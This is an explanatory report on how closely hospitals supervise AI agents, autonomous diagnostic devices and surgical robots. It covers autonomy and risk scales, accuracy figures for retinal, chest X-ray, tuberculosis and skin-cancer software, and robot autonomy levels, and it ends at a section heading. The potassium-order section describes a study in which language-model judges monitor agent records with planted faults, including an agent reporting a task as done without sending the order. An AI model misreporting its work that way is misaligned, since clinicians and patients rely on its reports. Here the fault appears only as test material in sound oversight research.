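# Limited Human Supervision of AI Agents in Hospitals: Diagnosis, Surgery and Logistics

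## What does limited supervision of a hospital AI agent mean?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, draft notes and schedule staff, and some of this software acts or settles a case before a clinician has approved its decision. Limited supervision means that a clinician does not approve every AI decision before it takes effect. It includes systems that a nurse watches and can stop, as well as software that closes cases no person has looked at. The danger depends on what the software is allowed to do, how bad a mistake would be, and whether anyone could still correct it.

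### Agents, devices and advice

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools or take actions, such as placing an order. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for medical agents, uses pneumonia to illustrate how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can describe the usual hospital treatment, while an agent with access to a patient's record could calculate the patient's risk scores, check allergies and drug interactions, look up earlier laboratory cultures, and then queue the antibiotics for a physician to sign.

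Researchers define AI agents in different ways. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of these features: a loop in which intermediate results shape the next step, calls to outside tools or databases, a memory of the task, or several components with delegated roles. This definition excludes a language model that answers a single medical question, but it is still broad. It includes a program that searches a record several times and then writes a summary, although the program changes nothing in the hospital.

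A fixed-purpose device is software that regulators have cleared for one narrow task, such as detecting diabetic eye disease in a photograph of the retina. It is simpler than an agent because it does not plan its own steps, but hospitals do not necessarily supervise it more closely. A hospital can let even a very simple program issue results that no clinician checks. "Medical device" is a broader legal term for any product, including software, that device law covers because its intended purpose is medical. An agent can be a medical device too.

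Clinical decision support is software that informs a clinician's decision. When it only advises, the clinician has to read the advice, decide, and enter the order by hand. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* that this keeps authority with the clinician but leads to extra work and copying errors. Avoiding these problems is much of the appeal of agents that prepare the order themselves.

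The deployer of an AI system is the hospital or other body that puts it into use, as distinct from the manufacturer. Deployers also shape how the system behaves. In the tasks that Jiang and colleagues wrote, the clinician gives the instruction, while the hospital's record-system administrators supply the local drug codes and dosing rules that the agent follows. If one of those rules were wrong, the agent would produce wrong orders even when working as its maker intended.

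### One potassium order under four arrangements

One of those test tasks is routine ward work. A clinician tells the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and order replacement potassium if it is low. Too little or too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm. The dose is 10 milliequivalents (mEq) by mouth for every 0.1 that the result falls below the threshold, and the goal is a level of 3.5. If the threshold is 3.5 and the result is 3.1, the agent should order 40 mEq. It must find the right patient, retrieve the right test, calculate the dose and send the order. The tests run in a simulated record system, so no order reaches a patient.

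Review before action means that a clinician must approve each AI decision before it takes effect. The agent saves the 40 mEq order as a draft, which a physician sees before the pharmacy or the nurse does. If the order is wrong, the physician deletes it before anyone acts on it.

With live monitoring, the AI acts while a person watches and can stop it. The agent now places the order itself, and a nurse or physician sees it on a screen and can cancel it until the patient swallows the dose. They may have an hour to cancel a tablet, but much less time to stop an infusion that has already started.

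In review after action, the AI acts first and a person checks some or all of its decisions later. For example, a physician might review the night's potassium orders the next morning, after the patients have absorbed the doses. The physician can still cancel further doses, order a new blood test, treat a potassium level that has risen too far, and correct the rule for future patients. If the hospital checks only one order in ten, most patients with a wrong order will not get this follow-up.

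Finally, a hospital can operate without routine review, so that a person checks an individual decision only if the AI or a patient raises a problem. The agent may hand a case to a person, which is called deferral, because it is uncertain or the case is outside its limits. Otherwise, staff discover a wrong order when the patient falls ill or when a later blood test, taken for another reason, shows an unexpected result. How much they can still undo depends on how long the error goes unnoticed.

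A pharmacist and a nurse usually handle a drug order before the drug reaches the patient, whether a person or an AI agent placed it. Their checks give some protection however the agent is supervised, but they catch some errors more easily than others. A pharmacist would probably question an order for 400 mEq by mouth. An ordinary dose ordered on the wrong patient's chart is much harder to notice, because the wristband the nurse checks will match the name on the order.

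*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether language models could detect errors of this sort. The experiment used 193 correct records of tasks in the same simulated record system, 137 from real agent runs and 56 scripted. Each was copied with a single fault inserted, such as another patient's number, a dose ten times too high or too low, or a skipped laboratory check. Only 34 of the 193 records contained a medication order, and 32 of those were scripted. A tenfold overdose received the highest of four grades of potential harm, which includes permanent injury and death. Fixed rules assigned the grades, and no clinician reviewed them. Six language models then judged the faulty and correct versions. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they could not distinguish the two versions if the fault left that answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct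 records as unsafe. When they saw the agent's actions and the record system's replies, they flagged faulty versions far more often than correct ones.

The judges were AI models, so the percentages may not be applied to physicians, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the agent skips the blood test and orders 40 mEq anyway. The draft looks the same as a sound one, and even a careful physician cannot tell the difference unless the screen also shows the test result that the order should be based on. How well review before action works therefore depends on the evidence that comes with the draft.

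The second gap is that clinicians can't review orders that never appear. An agent that misreads a low result as normal drafts no order, and an agent can also report a task as done without sending the order. Ghafouri planted both faults, and graded a missed magnesium replacement at the highest level of potential harm when the patient's magnesium was very low. Reviewing every order covers every decision only if the hospital also shows clinicians the cases in which the agent chose to do nothing.

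### Grading autonomy and grading risk

Several groups have tried to grade such systems on a scale. Ye and colleagues grade medical language models from L0 to L3 by what they are allowed to do. At L0, the model explains general facts, such as what MRI is. At L1, it extracts or summarizes information from a record, and at L2, it gives advice about a particular patient. At L3, it plans, calls tools and drafts an order, then queues the order for a clinician's signature.

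Even at the scale's top level, a person still reviews the agent's actions before they happen. Ye and colleagues mention agents that carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without a signature, but only as a future possibility. Xu and colleagues have their own scale, from A0 to A3, which goes further. The table applies both scales to the potassium case.

| What the software does | L0–L3 scale | A0–A3 scale |
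|---|---|---|
| Explains what low potassium means | L0 | A0, suggest only |
| Lists this patient's potassium results | L1 | A0, suggest only |
| Advises whether this patient needs a replacement | L2 | A0, suggest only |
| Drafts the order and waits for a signature | L3 | A1, draft for sign-off |
| Places the order after automatic checks, and asks a person about high-risk ones | Off the scale | A2, execute with gates |
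| Completes the whole task without step-by-step approval | Off the scale | A3, autonomous execution |

Even for A3, Xu and colleagues recommend live monitoring with an immediate stop, and logs for review after action. Neither scale's designers recommend omitting routine review at any level. Surgical robots have their own autonomy levels.

Autonomy describes how much the software does before a person steps in. Xu and colleagues classify the harm an error could do separately, using four risk tiers. R0 covers administrative and operational work, where errors mostly disrupt workflow, billing, compliance or privacy. R1 covers information for patients, which may mislead them without directly driving a clinical decision. R2 covers clinical decision support, where an error can affect diagnosis or treatment even though a clinician signs off. R3 covers direct or time-critical action, where an error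 can cause immediate harm.

In the survey's ratings, more autonomy does not always mean more risk. Hospital automation, such as scheduling and the assignment of billing codes, has a typical autonomy of A2 and a risk of R0. Diagnostic support has a lower autonomy, A0 to A1, but a higher risk, R2. Risk can also differ when autonomy is the same. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation of consent for trial participants. Tools with equal autonomy could produce both, but a mistake in the explanation could lead someone to join a trial they have misunderstood.

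Risk also depends on the patient. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, a framework from June 2026, treats scheduling a follow-up visit as low risk in general but higher risk when the patient has had low blood pressure or worsening kidney function. Similarly, because the kidneys clear potassium from the body, a 40 mEq dose that would be routine for one patient could be dangerous for another whose kidneys are failing. A single risk label for the potassium agent would not reflect these differences between patients.

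The separation is incomplete. Xu and colleagues define their tiers by the directness of harm as well as its severity, and directness depends partly on whether a person must approve the action. A potassium order that waits for a signature fits R2, but the same order without the signature looks like R3. Their recommendations also omit some hospital agents. They rate hospital automation as A2 and R0, but the minimum controls they list for A2 begin at R1, so a hospital would not find guidance there on how closely to watch a scheduling agent.

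Still, the idea of asking two questions has spread. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a framework with two similar axes in August 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The American Medical Association's nonbinding framework for clinical agents, published that October, also separates evidence and risk from authority and oversight, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

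### What "agentic" products do

Vendors often call their products "agentic", which suggests that they rank near the top of these scales. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, physicians and researchers. They found no shared meaning for the term, which one professor of medicine called "kind of a buzzword." Developers spoke of planning, memory and tool use, while people closer to clinical work tended to mean automating a workflow with fixed steps.

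Nearly all the participants agreed that the systems in use needed continued human oversight. One researcher called current systems "0% autonomous" because a physician was always in the loop. Another participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. The assistant cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that marketing promises more autonomy than hospitals allow, and that loose vocabulary helps this gap persist. The vocabulary also lets developers, hospitals and regulators each place responsibility on someone else, while clinicians stay liable whether or not they follow the AI's advice.

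This is good evidence of how informed people understood the market in late 2025, but weaker evidence of what every product did, because the researchers relied on participants' accounts and did not observe the systems at work. Most participants came from academic medical centers, technology companies or research institutions. Few were frontline clinicians with little experience of AI, and few were hospital administrators or regulators, who might know of arrangements that others do not.

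Other sources suggest the same, however. Xu and colleagues found no A3 deployment among the 223 studies they reviewed, and only six pilot deployments and six prospective studies in live clinical settings. Their search ended in October 2025. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) still describes multistep work with little real-time human review as a risk that lies mostly beyond current deployments. The label "agent" is also still used loosely. In September 2026 Oracle Health, a supplier of electronic health records, extended its "Clinical AI Agent" to nurses in the United States. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* lists voice commands for finding information, summaries of the patient's history, and charting by voice, none of which orders a treatment.

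Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also write that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care. This is plausible for agents built on language models, which the interviews were about, but some fixed-purpose devices do give a diagnostic result without a clinician checking it.

### Three measures of accuracy

The software's error rate matters a great deal when no clinician checks its results. Studies of diagnostic software usually report it with three measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

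Negative predictive value is the most relevant of these when software closes a case as normal, but it depends heavily on how common the disease is. If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 1,000 people of whom 10 are ill, it clears 891 healthy people and misses one who is ill, so 99.9% of its negative results are correct. If 300 of the 1,000 are ill, the same test clears 630 healthy people and misses 30 who are ill, so only about 95% of its negative results are correct. A specialist clinic that relies on a negative predictive value from a screening program, where few people are ill, can therefore badly underestimate how many sick patients will be sent home.

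## Which diagnoses are made without a clinician checking each one?

The diagnoses that no clinician checks are mostly narrow ones made by fixed-purpose devices. These devices screen for diabetic damage in the retina, tuberculosis or any abnormality on a chest X-ray, and cancer in skin lesions. A specialist or laboratory usually checks a positive result, but a negative result often gets no further check, so a missed disease may stay hidden until the next screening appointment or until the patient gets worse. Breast screening works differently. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in mammography, radiologists still read every scan.

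### Diabetic eye screening

Each year, more than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision from diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Early treatment prevents much of this loss, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended. With IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorized, patients can have the exam at a primary care office.

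A member of staff takes four photographs of the patient's retinas, and one algorithm checks within seconds whether they are sharp and show the right area. If not, the operator tries again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A second algorithm then looks for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into one result. Patients with more than mild retinopathy go to an eye specialist. The others come back for another test in a year, and no clinician looks at their photographs.

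*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites to test IDx-DR. Existing staff took the retinal images after four hours of training. Expert photographers also imaged each patient with better equipment, and a specialist reading center graded those images to provide the reference diagnoses. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the system flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the team had discussed with the FDA. The paper lists IDx, the manufacturer, among the researchers' affiliations.

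The system cleared 581 people, 25 of whom (about 4%) should have seen a specialist. It flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form of the disease. When the reference included a scan that shows swelling inside the retina, the system missed four of the 51 participants whose sight was under threat. Many of these patients would otherwise have had no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists' sensitivity was 33% to 73% against the same grading scale.

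IDx-DR cannot give a diagnosis when the photographs are too poor. It gave none for 33 of the 852 participants who had a reference grading, and ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. A clinic that treated a failed photograph as a negative result would send such people home. The system also looks only for diabetic retinopathy, so six participants with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration received negative results. The FDA has authorized it only for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

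The device is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of such tools. Its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* lists a competitor, EyeArt, as a second system that the FDA allows to work without human evaluation, with a reported sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 88%. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of another competitor, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

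*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes the system's use on inpatients at a specialist diabetes center in Karlsburg, Germany. These patients probably have more eye disease than people seen in a family doctor's office, so negative results are probably less reliable for them.

### Closing only the confidently normal X-rays

Software that reads chest X-rays usually produces a score, and the hospital decides which scores allow a case to be closed without a radiologist. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* describes a simple method. A program scored ten abnormalities, such as nodules and fluid around the lung, from 0 to 100, and the researchers subtracted the highest score from 100 to get a "normality" score. With a threshold of 95, the software would close an X-ray whose highest abnormality score is 3 (a normality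 of 97) and send one whose highest score is 40 (a normality of 60) to a radiologist. Raising the threshold gives radiologists more X-rays to read, but the software closes fewer abnormal ones by mistake.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal. The hospital sets the software's threshold for 99% sensitivity, so it flags 198 of the abnormal X-rays and misses 2. At that setting, it also clears 40% of the normal ones, or 3,920 of 9,800. The hospital therefore closes 3,922 X-rays as normal without a radiologist seeing them, 2 of them wrongly, and radiologists read the other 6,078. That is one error in almost 2,000 closed cases, but the rate is low largely because disease is rare. A hospital that closed all 10,000 as normal without reading them would still be right about 98% of them.

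ChestLink, made by Oxipit, issues a report by itself only when it finds no abnormality, and a radiologist reads the rest. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, write that Oxipit obtained the first CE mark, the European approval for medical devices, for this kind of autonomous reporting. They write that hospitals want it because the United Kingdom has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. But British hospitals cannot use ChestLink autonomously, because UK radiation rules require a human to sign off each report.

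According to Nash and colleagues, studies have reached sensitivities above 99% at thresholds suited to autonomous reporting, but specificity then fell to between 28% and 67%. Radiologists would still have to read a third to nearly three-quarters of the normal X-rays. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) evaluated software that flagged 62 of 64 abnormal X-rays and cleared 346 of 458 normal ones. They compare it with a similar tool that had a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 28.0% in a Danish study. Only about 28% of the X-rays in that study were normal.

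A program that works well as a radiologist's assistant may be unsuitable for closing cases without one. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye, another Oxipit product, on the X-rays of 1,470 patients. ChestEye labeled 1,089 of them as free of heart and lung findings, but 93 of those (8.5%) had findings. It also missed 29 of 65 nodules, which can be early cancers.

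Researchers disagree on what counts as a "normal" X-ray. Nash and colleagues point out that some count any old or harmless change as abnormal, while others allow minor findings. Under the strict definition, more of the software's "normal" results count as errors, and there are fewer X-rays it can report on its own. A patient whose X-ray is correctly reported as normal may still need more tests. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan, but software that analyzes only the image cannot take the weight loss into account.

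### Tuberculosis software in place of a reader

Tuberculosis programs use the same kind of score, often because they have nobody to read the X-rays. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted software "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over in populations that need screening. The recommendation is conditional and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low, but guidelines from WHO (2025) maintain it.

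WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains how an expert panel reached this position. The panel looked at independent evaluations of three programs without knowing which brand was which. The evaluators set each program to catch 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. Specificity varied widely between settings for both software and humans, and the ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference. The panel also noted that in many clinics the person reading the X-ray has no training in radiology, so the comparison with skilled readers may have understated the software's value.

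The software may decide only whether someone needs a further test for tuberculosis. People who score above the threshold should have a confirmatory test before they start treatment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), which reproduces WHO's announcement. Those who score below it leave the tuberculosis pathway. If they came to a clinic because they felt ill, staff should look for another cause. The software is little help with this because WHO had no data on how well it distinguishes between lung diseases.

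*Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) tested CAD4TB, one of the leading programs, on people whom health workers had sought out in South African communities. It pooled five studies, comparing 501 people who had tuberculosis with 938 who did not. Catching 90% of the cases required a threshold of 5 out of 100, compared with the developer's setting of 50. At that threshold, specificity was 44.9%, well below WHO's target of more than 70%. The program also did worse in people with HIV and in people without symptoms. Giving a laboratory test only to people the software flagged would cost 20% to 53% less per patient found and treated than testing everyone, but it would find fewer patients.

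Someone has to choose the threshold for each place, and this often goes wrong. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, reports that many users do not know they can change it. If they keep the manufacturer's setting, they may miss cases. The team is enthusiastic about the software when it works. Their project in Manila used it to help screen more than 20,000 people, and over 60% of those with confirmed tuberculosis had reported no symptoms.

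The table shows how reliable negative results were in four of these studies. The Danish and South African rows apply the published accuracy to 10,000 cases. The South African row also assumes that 2.6% of people have tuberculosis, as in the five studies that Scott and colleagues pooled.

| Study | Share with the condition | Cases cleared | Cleared wrongly | Wrong share of cleared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
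| Eye screening, Abràmoff and colleagues | 24% | 581 | 25 | 4.3% |
| Chest X-rays, Kumar and colleagues | 12% | 348 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Chest X-rays, Danish study | 72% | 849 | 65 | 7.7% |
| Tuberculosis, Scott and colleagues | 2.6% | 4,399 | 26 | 0.6% |

The Danish software had the highest sensitivity of the four, but its negative results were the least reliable because nearly three-quarters of the X-rays were abnormal. The errors also differ in seriousness, since an "abnormal" X-ray may show nothing worse than an old rib fracture, while all 26 people in the last row have tuberculosis. Somewhat reassuringly, Scott and colleagues also found that the software caught almost all the patients who were probably infectious.

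### Skin cancer referrals in England

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, sorts patients whom a family doctor has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. Only about 6% of such referrals turn out to be cancer. A trained staff member photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and the software assigns it to one of seven categories, from melanoma to benign. If two categories are possible, it reports the more dangerous one.

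DERM may discharge a patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist's review if it labels every lesion benign. A dermatologist reviews the images of any lesion it labels as cancer or pre-cancer. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for assessment by DERM, including those that are ulcerated, too large for the lens, hidden by hair or tattoos, or on the palms, soles or genitals.

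*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) followed DERM at two National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in 2021 and 2022. Some of the authors work for Skin Analytics. A dermatologist employed by the company looked at every case that DERM marked for discharge and could overrule it. These reviewers overruled 583 of 1,561 discharges with the first version of the software, and 12 of those patients had skin cancer. They overruled 734 of 1,783 with the second version, and none of those patients had cancer.

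In those last figures, hundreds of extra referrals found nothing, which is the best argument for letting DERM work alone. A more recent study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), is evidence against this. It covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital trust in northwest England, starting in November 2024. Dermatologists there reviewed the images of 311 lesions for which the software had suggested a diagnosis. They sent 80 to a clinic, 35 of these were biopsied, and four that DERM had called benign were cancers: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, a type that rarely spreads. The dermatologists discharged the other 231 lesions without a biopsy, so the count excludes any cancer that both they and the software missed.

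In the study by Earnshaw and colleagues, DERM also detected 95.3% of cancers among the lesions with a biopsy result, against 88.5% for dermatologists. The dermatologists had nevertheless been suspicious enough to send those lesions for biopsy or removal, even when cancer was not their leading diagnosis. The sample also contained few of the lesions that DERM would discharge, so these detection rates are weak evidence about the safety of discharge, and the four missed cancers are better evidence.

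The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, had to decide with less information. In draft guidance, its committee asked for more research first, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. The final version, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence. It requires a health professional to review patients with black or brown skin, because the main studies included almost none. For other patients, this review is one of several possible safeguards. NICE updated the evidence plan in March 2026 but did not change the recommendations.

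NICE cites an estimate that a second look by a professional would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If 600 of 10,000 lesions are cancers, DERM alone would miss 30 of them and DERM with a reviewer would miss 12. Finding those 18 would require a dermatologist to review every discharge, and reviewers also send many harmless lesions on to the hospital. NICE found no evidence that DERM alone misses more cancers than dermatologists do, although neither of the two studies that compared them directly was designed to prove equivalence.

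Some hospitals already discharge patients without a clinician checking the AI's diagnosis. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London does this for patients with benign skin results, according to Skin Analytics' *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS FT pioneers autonomous AI dermatology*. The company's *The world's most advanced AI skin cancer pathways* reports that it had assessed more than 260,000 NHS patients by December 2025. That total includes patients at hospitals where dermatologists still reviewed every discharge, so DERM, the company's AI system, discharged fewer patients than that on its own.

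### General diagnostic agents

An agent that could diagnose any illness would be far more useful than a device that recognizes only one, but it could also be wrong in many more ways. Neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allows a fully autonomous AI to practice medicine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. In a Utah pilot, a chatbot renews prescriptions, but people still oversaw its decisions when the newspaper reported on it. Google has tested AMIE, a system that interviews patients, with a physician reviewing its conclusions afterwards.

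Microsoft's MAI-DxO is one of the strongest of these systems. It works through a case in steps, choosing which tests to order before making a diagnosis. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), it was more accurate than generalist physicians on two collections of clinical cases in a peer-reviewed study, and the tests it chose had a lower estimated cost. The study used simulated cases, not real patients.

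Simulation is a fair way to find out whether an agent can reason from evidence to a diagnosis. Researchers can give the same case to a physician and a machine, they know the right answer, and a mistake hurts nobody. They can also count the tests each one orders, which matters because an agent that orders every test will find more disease but may also do more harm. The MAI-DxO result is good evidence that software can now outperform generalists on this kind of task.

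Simulated cases supply the facts in order, but in a clinic somebody has to draw them out of a patient who may forget a symptom or think it too trivial to mention. In an Oxford study described by The Spokesman-Review, about 1,200 volunteers read detailed medical scenarios and then played the patient in conversations with chatbots built on OpenAI and Meta models. The conversations led to the right condition only 34% of the time and were essentially no better than Google at guiding people to the right decision. Newer models are more capable and may ask better questions, but only tests with real people can show whether they do.

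Simulation also reveals little about safety when nobody reviews the result. If every case in a collection has a disease to find, the score doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly reassure someone or send a healthy person for tests. Researchers have at least some of these figures for the fixed-purpose devices from ordinary clinics. They would need them for each type of complaint a general agent handles, because an error rate that is safe for a sore throat would be unacceptable for chest pain.

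### Patients who may not know

Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that people in sub-Saharan Africa are already receiving diagnoses from software without knowing it and without any way to ask for a human opinion. They use "agent" more broadly than most engineers do, to mean any system that analyzes a patient's data and produces a result for someone to act on, with no mandatory human review in between. Their definition includes tuberculosis software, even though it does no planning.

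Brown and Yamoah reason that a clinician who endorses a result is accountable for it. Without that endorsement, nobody clearly is, and a patient who does not know that software was involved will not think to question it. Their first example is Tanzania, where programs can use tuberculosis software at sites with no trained reader, and a false negative sends an infectious person home. In Zambia, researchers showed that software could detect eye disease and tuberculosis accurately, but did not address what patients knew or agreed to. In Ghana, chatbots on mobile phones collect symptoms and advise people whether to seek care, which may be the only triage some users get. Brown and Yamoah want disclosure in the patient's own language, a route to human review before anyone acts on the result, and an explanation that the patient can follow.

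There is little evidence for the problem. Brown and Yamoah collected no data from patients, and they call their principles hypotheses. They infer from how the programs work that Tanzanian patients are not told about the software. This may well be correct, but nobody appears to have asked the patients. For Ghana, they rely on a general review of telemedicine. They also treat the software's result as more final than it is in tuberculosis screening, where a positive score should lead to a laboratory test. Their concern applies most to people with negative scores.

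The shortage of radiologists is the strongest argument against letting every patient insist on one before anything is done. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* names the global lack of qualified radiologists as a key remaining barrier to tuberculosis screening by X-ray. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa*, which covers 17 surveys, found abnormal X-rays in an average of 83% of people with confirmed disease. It recommends software because software removes the need for a radiologist on site. If patients could insist on a radiologist, many programs could not operate, and the people they serve would go back to having no X-ray reading.

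Despite the shortage, patients should be told that a computer has read their X-ray and that it can be wrong. A health worker can explain this in a sentence or two, and Brown and Yamoah prefer a spoken notice like this to a long consent form. In England, NICE expects patients to give informed consent before DERM assesses them, and there is no obvious reason to tell a patient in Tanzania less.

Review by a radiologist is harder to provide, and it may not be what the patient most needs. WHO's panel found little difference in accuracy between human readers and software, and laboratory tests are the standard for judging both in studies. Someone with a low score and a persistent cough would therefore probably gain more from a sputum test than from a second opinion on the X-ray, especially if they have HIV, which makes the software less accurate. A right to that test would require more test cartridges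 but no more radiologists, and programs adopt the software partly to save cartridges.

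## How much do surgical robots do without a surgeon?

Most surgical robots move only when a surgeon moves the controls. A few cut by themselves while the surgeon watches, following a plan that the surgeon has approved. Robots that choose their own movements have completed parts of operations on dead tissue and, more recently, a few short procedures on live animals. A robot's mistake in cutting bone can be harder to correct than a diagnosis missed by software, which another test may catch.

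### Six levels of autonomy

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed a six-level scale for medical robots, similar to the one engineers use to grade self-driving cars by how much the driver still has to do. The table gives an example machine for each level that has one. The robot counts in the last column come from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a review in npj Digital Medicine.

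| Level | What the robot does | Example | FDA-cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | da Vinci, for keyhole surgery | Included in Level 1 |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or limits a movement that the surgeon controls throughout | Mako, which resists if the surgeon pushes the saw past a planned boundary | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task that the surgeon starts | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet | 4 |
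| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a surgeon's supervision | None | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole operation with no person needed | None | 0 |

Researchers apply the levels differently. Lee and colleagues have no Level 0, so they put da Vinci at Level 1 with the robots that guide the surgeon's hand. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4 because in both the machine cuts the tissue by itself. That is too high by Yang and colleagues' definitions, under which a Level 4 robot makes medical decisions. Laser eye surgery is closer to their Level 2, because the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye before the laser starts.

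The FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, on the grounds that every system it has cleared needs a surgeon's direct and continuous control. That seems inconsistent with a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues also argue that automation now challenges the FDA's assumption.

### The robots that the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues screened almost 38,000 records from 2015 to December 2023 in FDA databases and found 49 surgical robots. They put 86% of these at Level 1, 8% at Level 2 and 6% at Level 3. The Level 3 robots were TSolution One, one that plans and guides prostate biopsies, and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants. Here too, the level is a poor guide to the danger, since choosing the wrong hair follicle does far less damage than cutting a hip badly.

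The more autonomous robots were more likely to have clinical test data. All three robots at Level 3 had such data, as did three of the four at Level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1 did.

Very little of this autonomy came from AI. Manufacturers reported machine learning to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots, which used it for tasks such as steering the camera and measuring distances. Manufacturers' websites advertised it for three more. A bone-milling robot follows a geometric plan and doesn't need to recognize what it is cutting, so its movements are much easier to predict than those of a robot that has learned to operate from examples.

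The FDA has cleared more robots since the review ended, including two that still rely on a surgeon's decisions. A surgeon controls da Vinci 5, cleared in March 2024, by hand. HYDROS, cleared that August as a successor to AquaBeam, uses AI to help the surgeon plan the treatment.

### Carrying out an approved plan

In a knee replacement with TSolution One, software designs a plan from the patient's anatomy. The surgeon checks the plan and then registers the bone, which means matching the plan to the bone's position on the operating table. The robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor. With AquaBeam, the surgeon uses ultrasound and a camera inside the urinary tract to map the tissue to remove. A robotically controlled waterjet then removes it without heat. The surgeon runs the jet with a foot pedal and can stop it by releasing the pedal.

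The surgeon therefore supervises both machines in two ways, by reviewing the plan before the robot cuts and by monitoring the cutting live. The review matters more than it may seem to, because live monitoring is poor at catching a mistake in the plan. If the registration is off by 3 mm, the robot will cut 3 mm away from the right place, but the monitor will show it exactly on course because the picture relies on the same registration. The surgeon can notice the error only by looking at the bone itself. Lawsuits over AI-assisted surgical navigation allege that a similar fault, a false picture of where the instrument was, caused injuries.

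Stopping the robot prevents further cutting but leaves a half-finished cavity, which the surgeon has to complete by hand. *Surgery 4.0* describes radiosurgery as a similar case, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. A clinician can interrupt the beam but cannot see the tissue change during treatment.

### SRT-H

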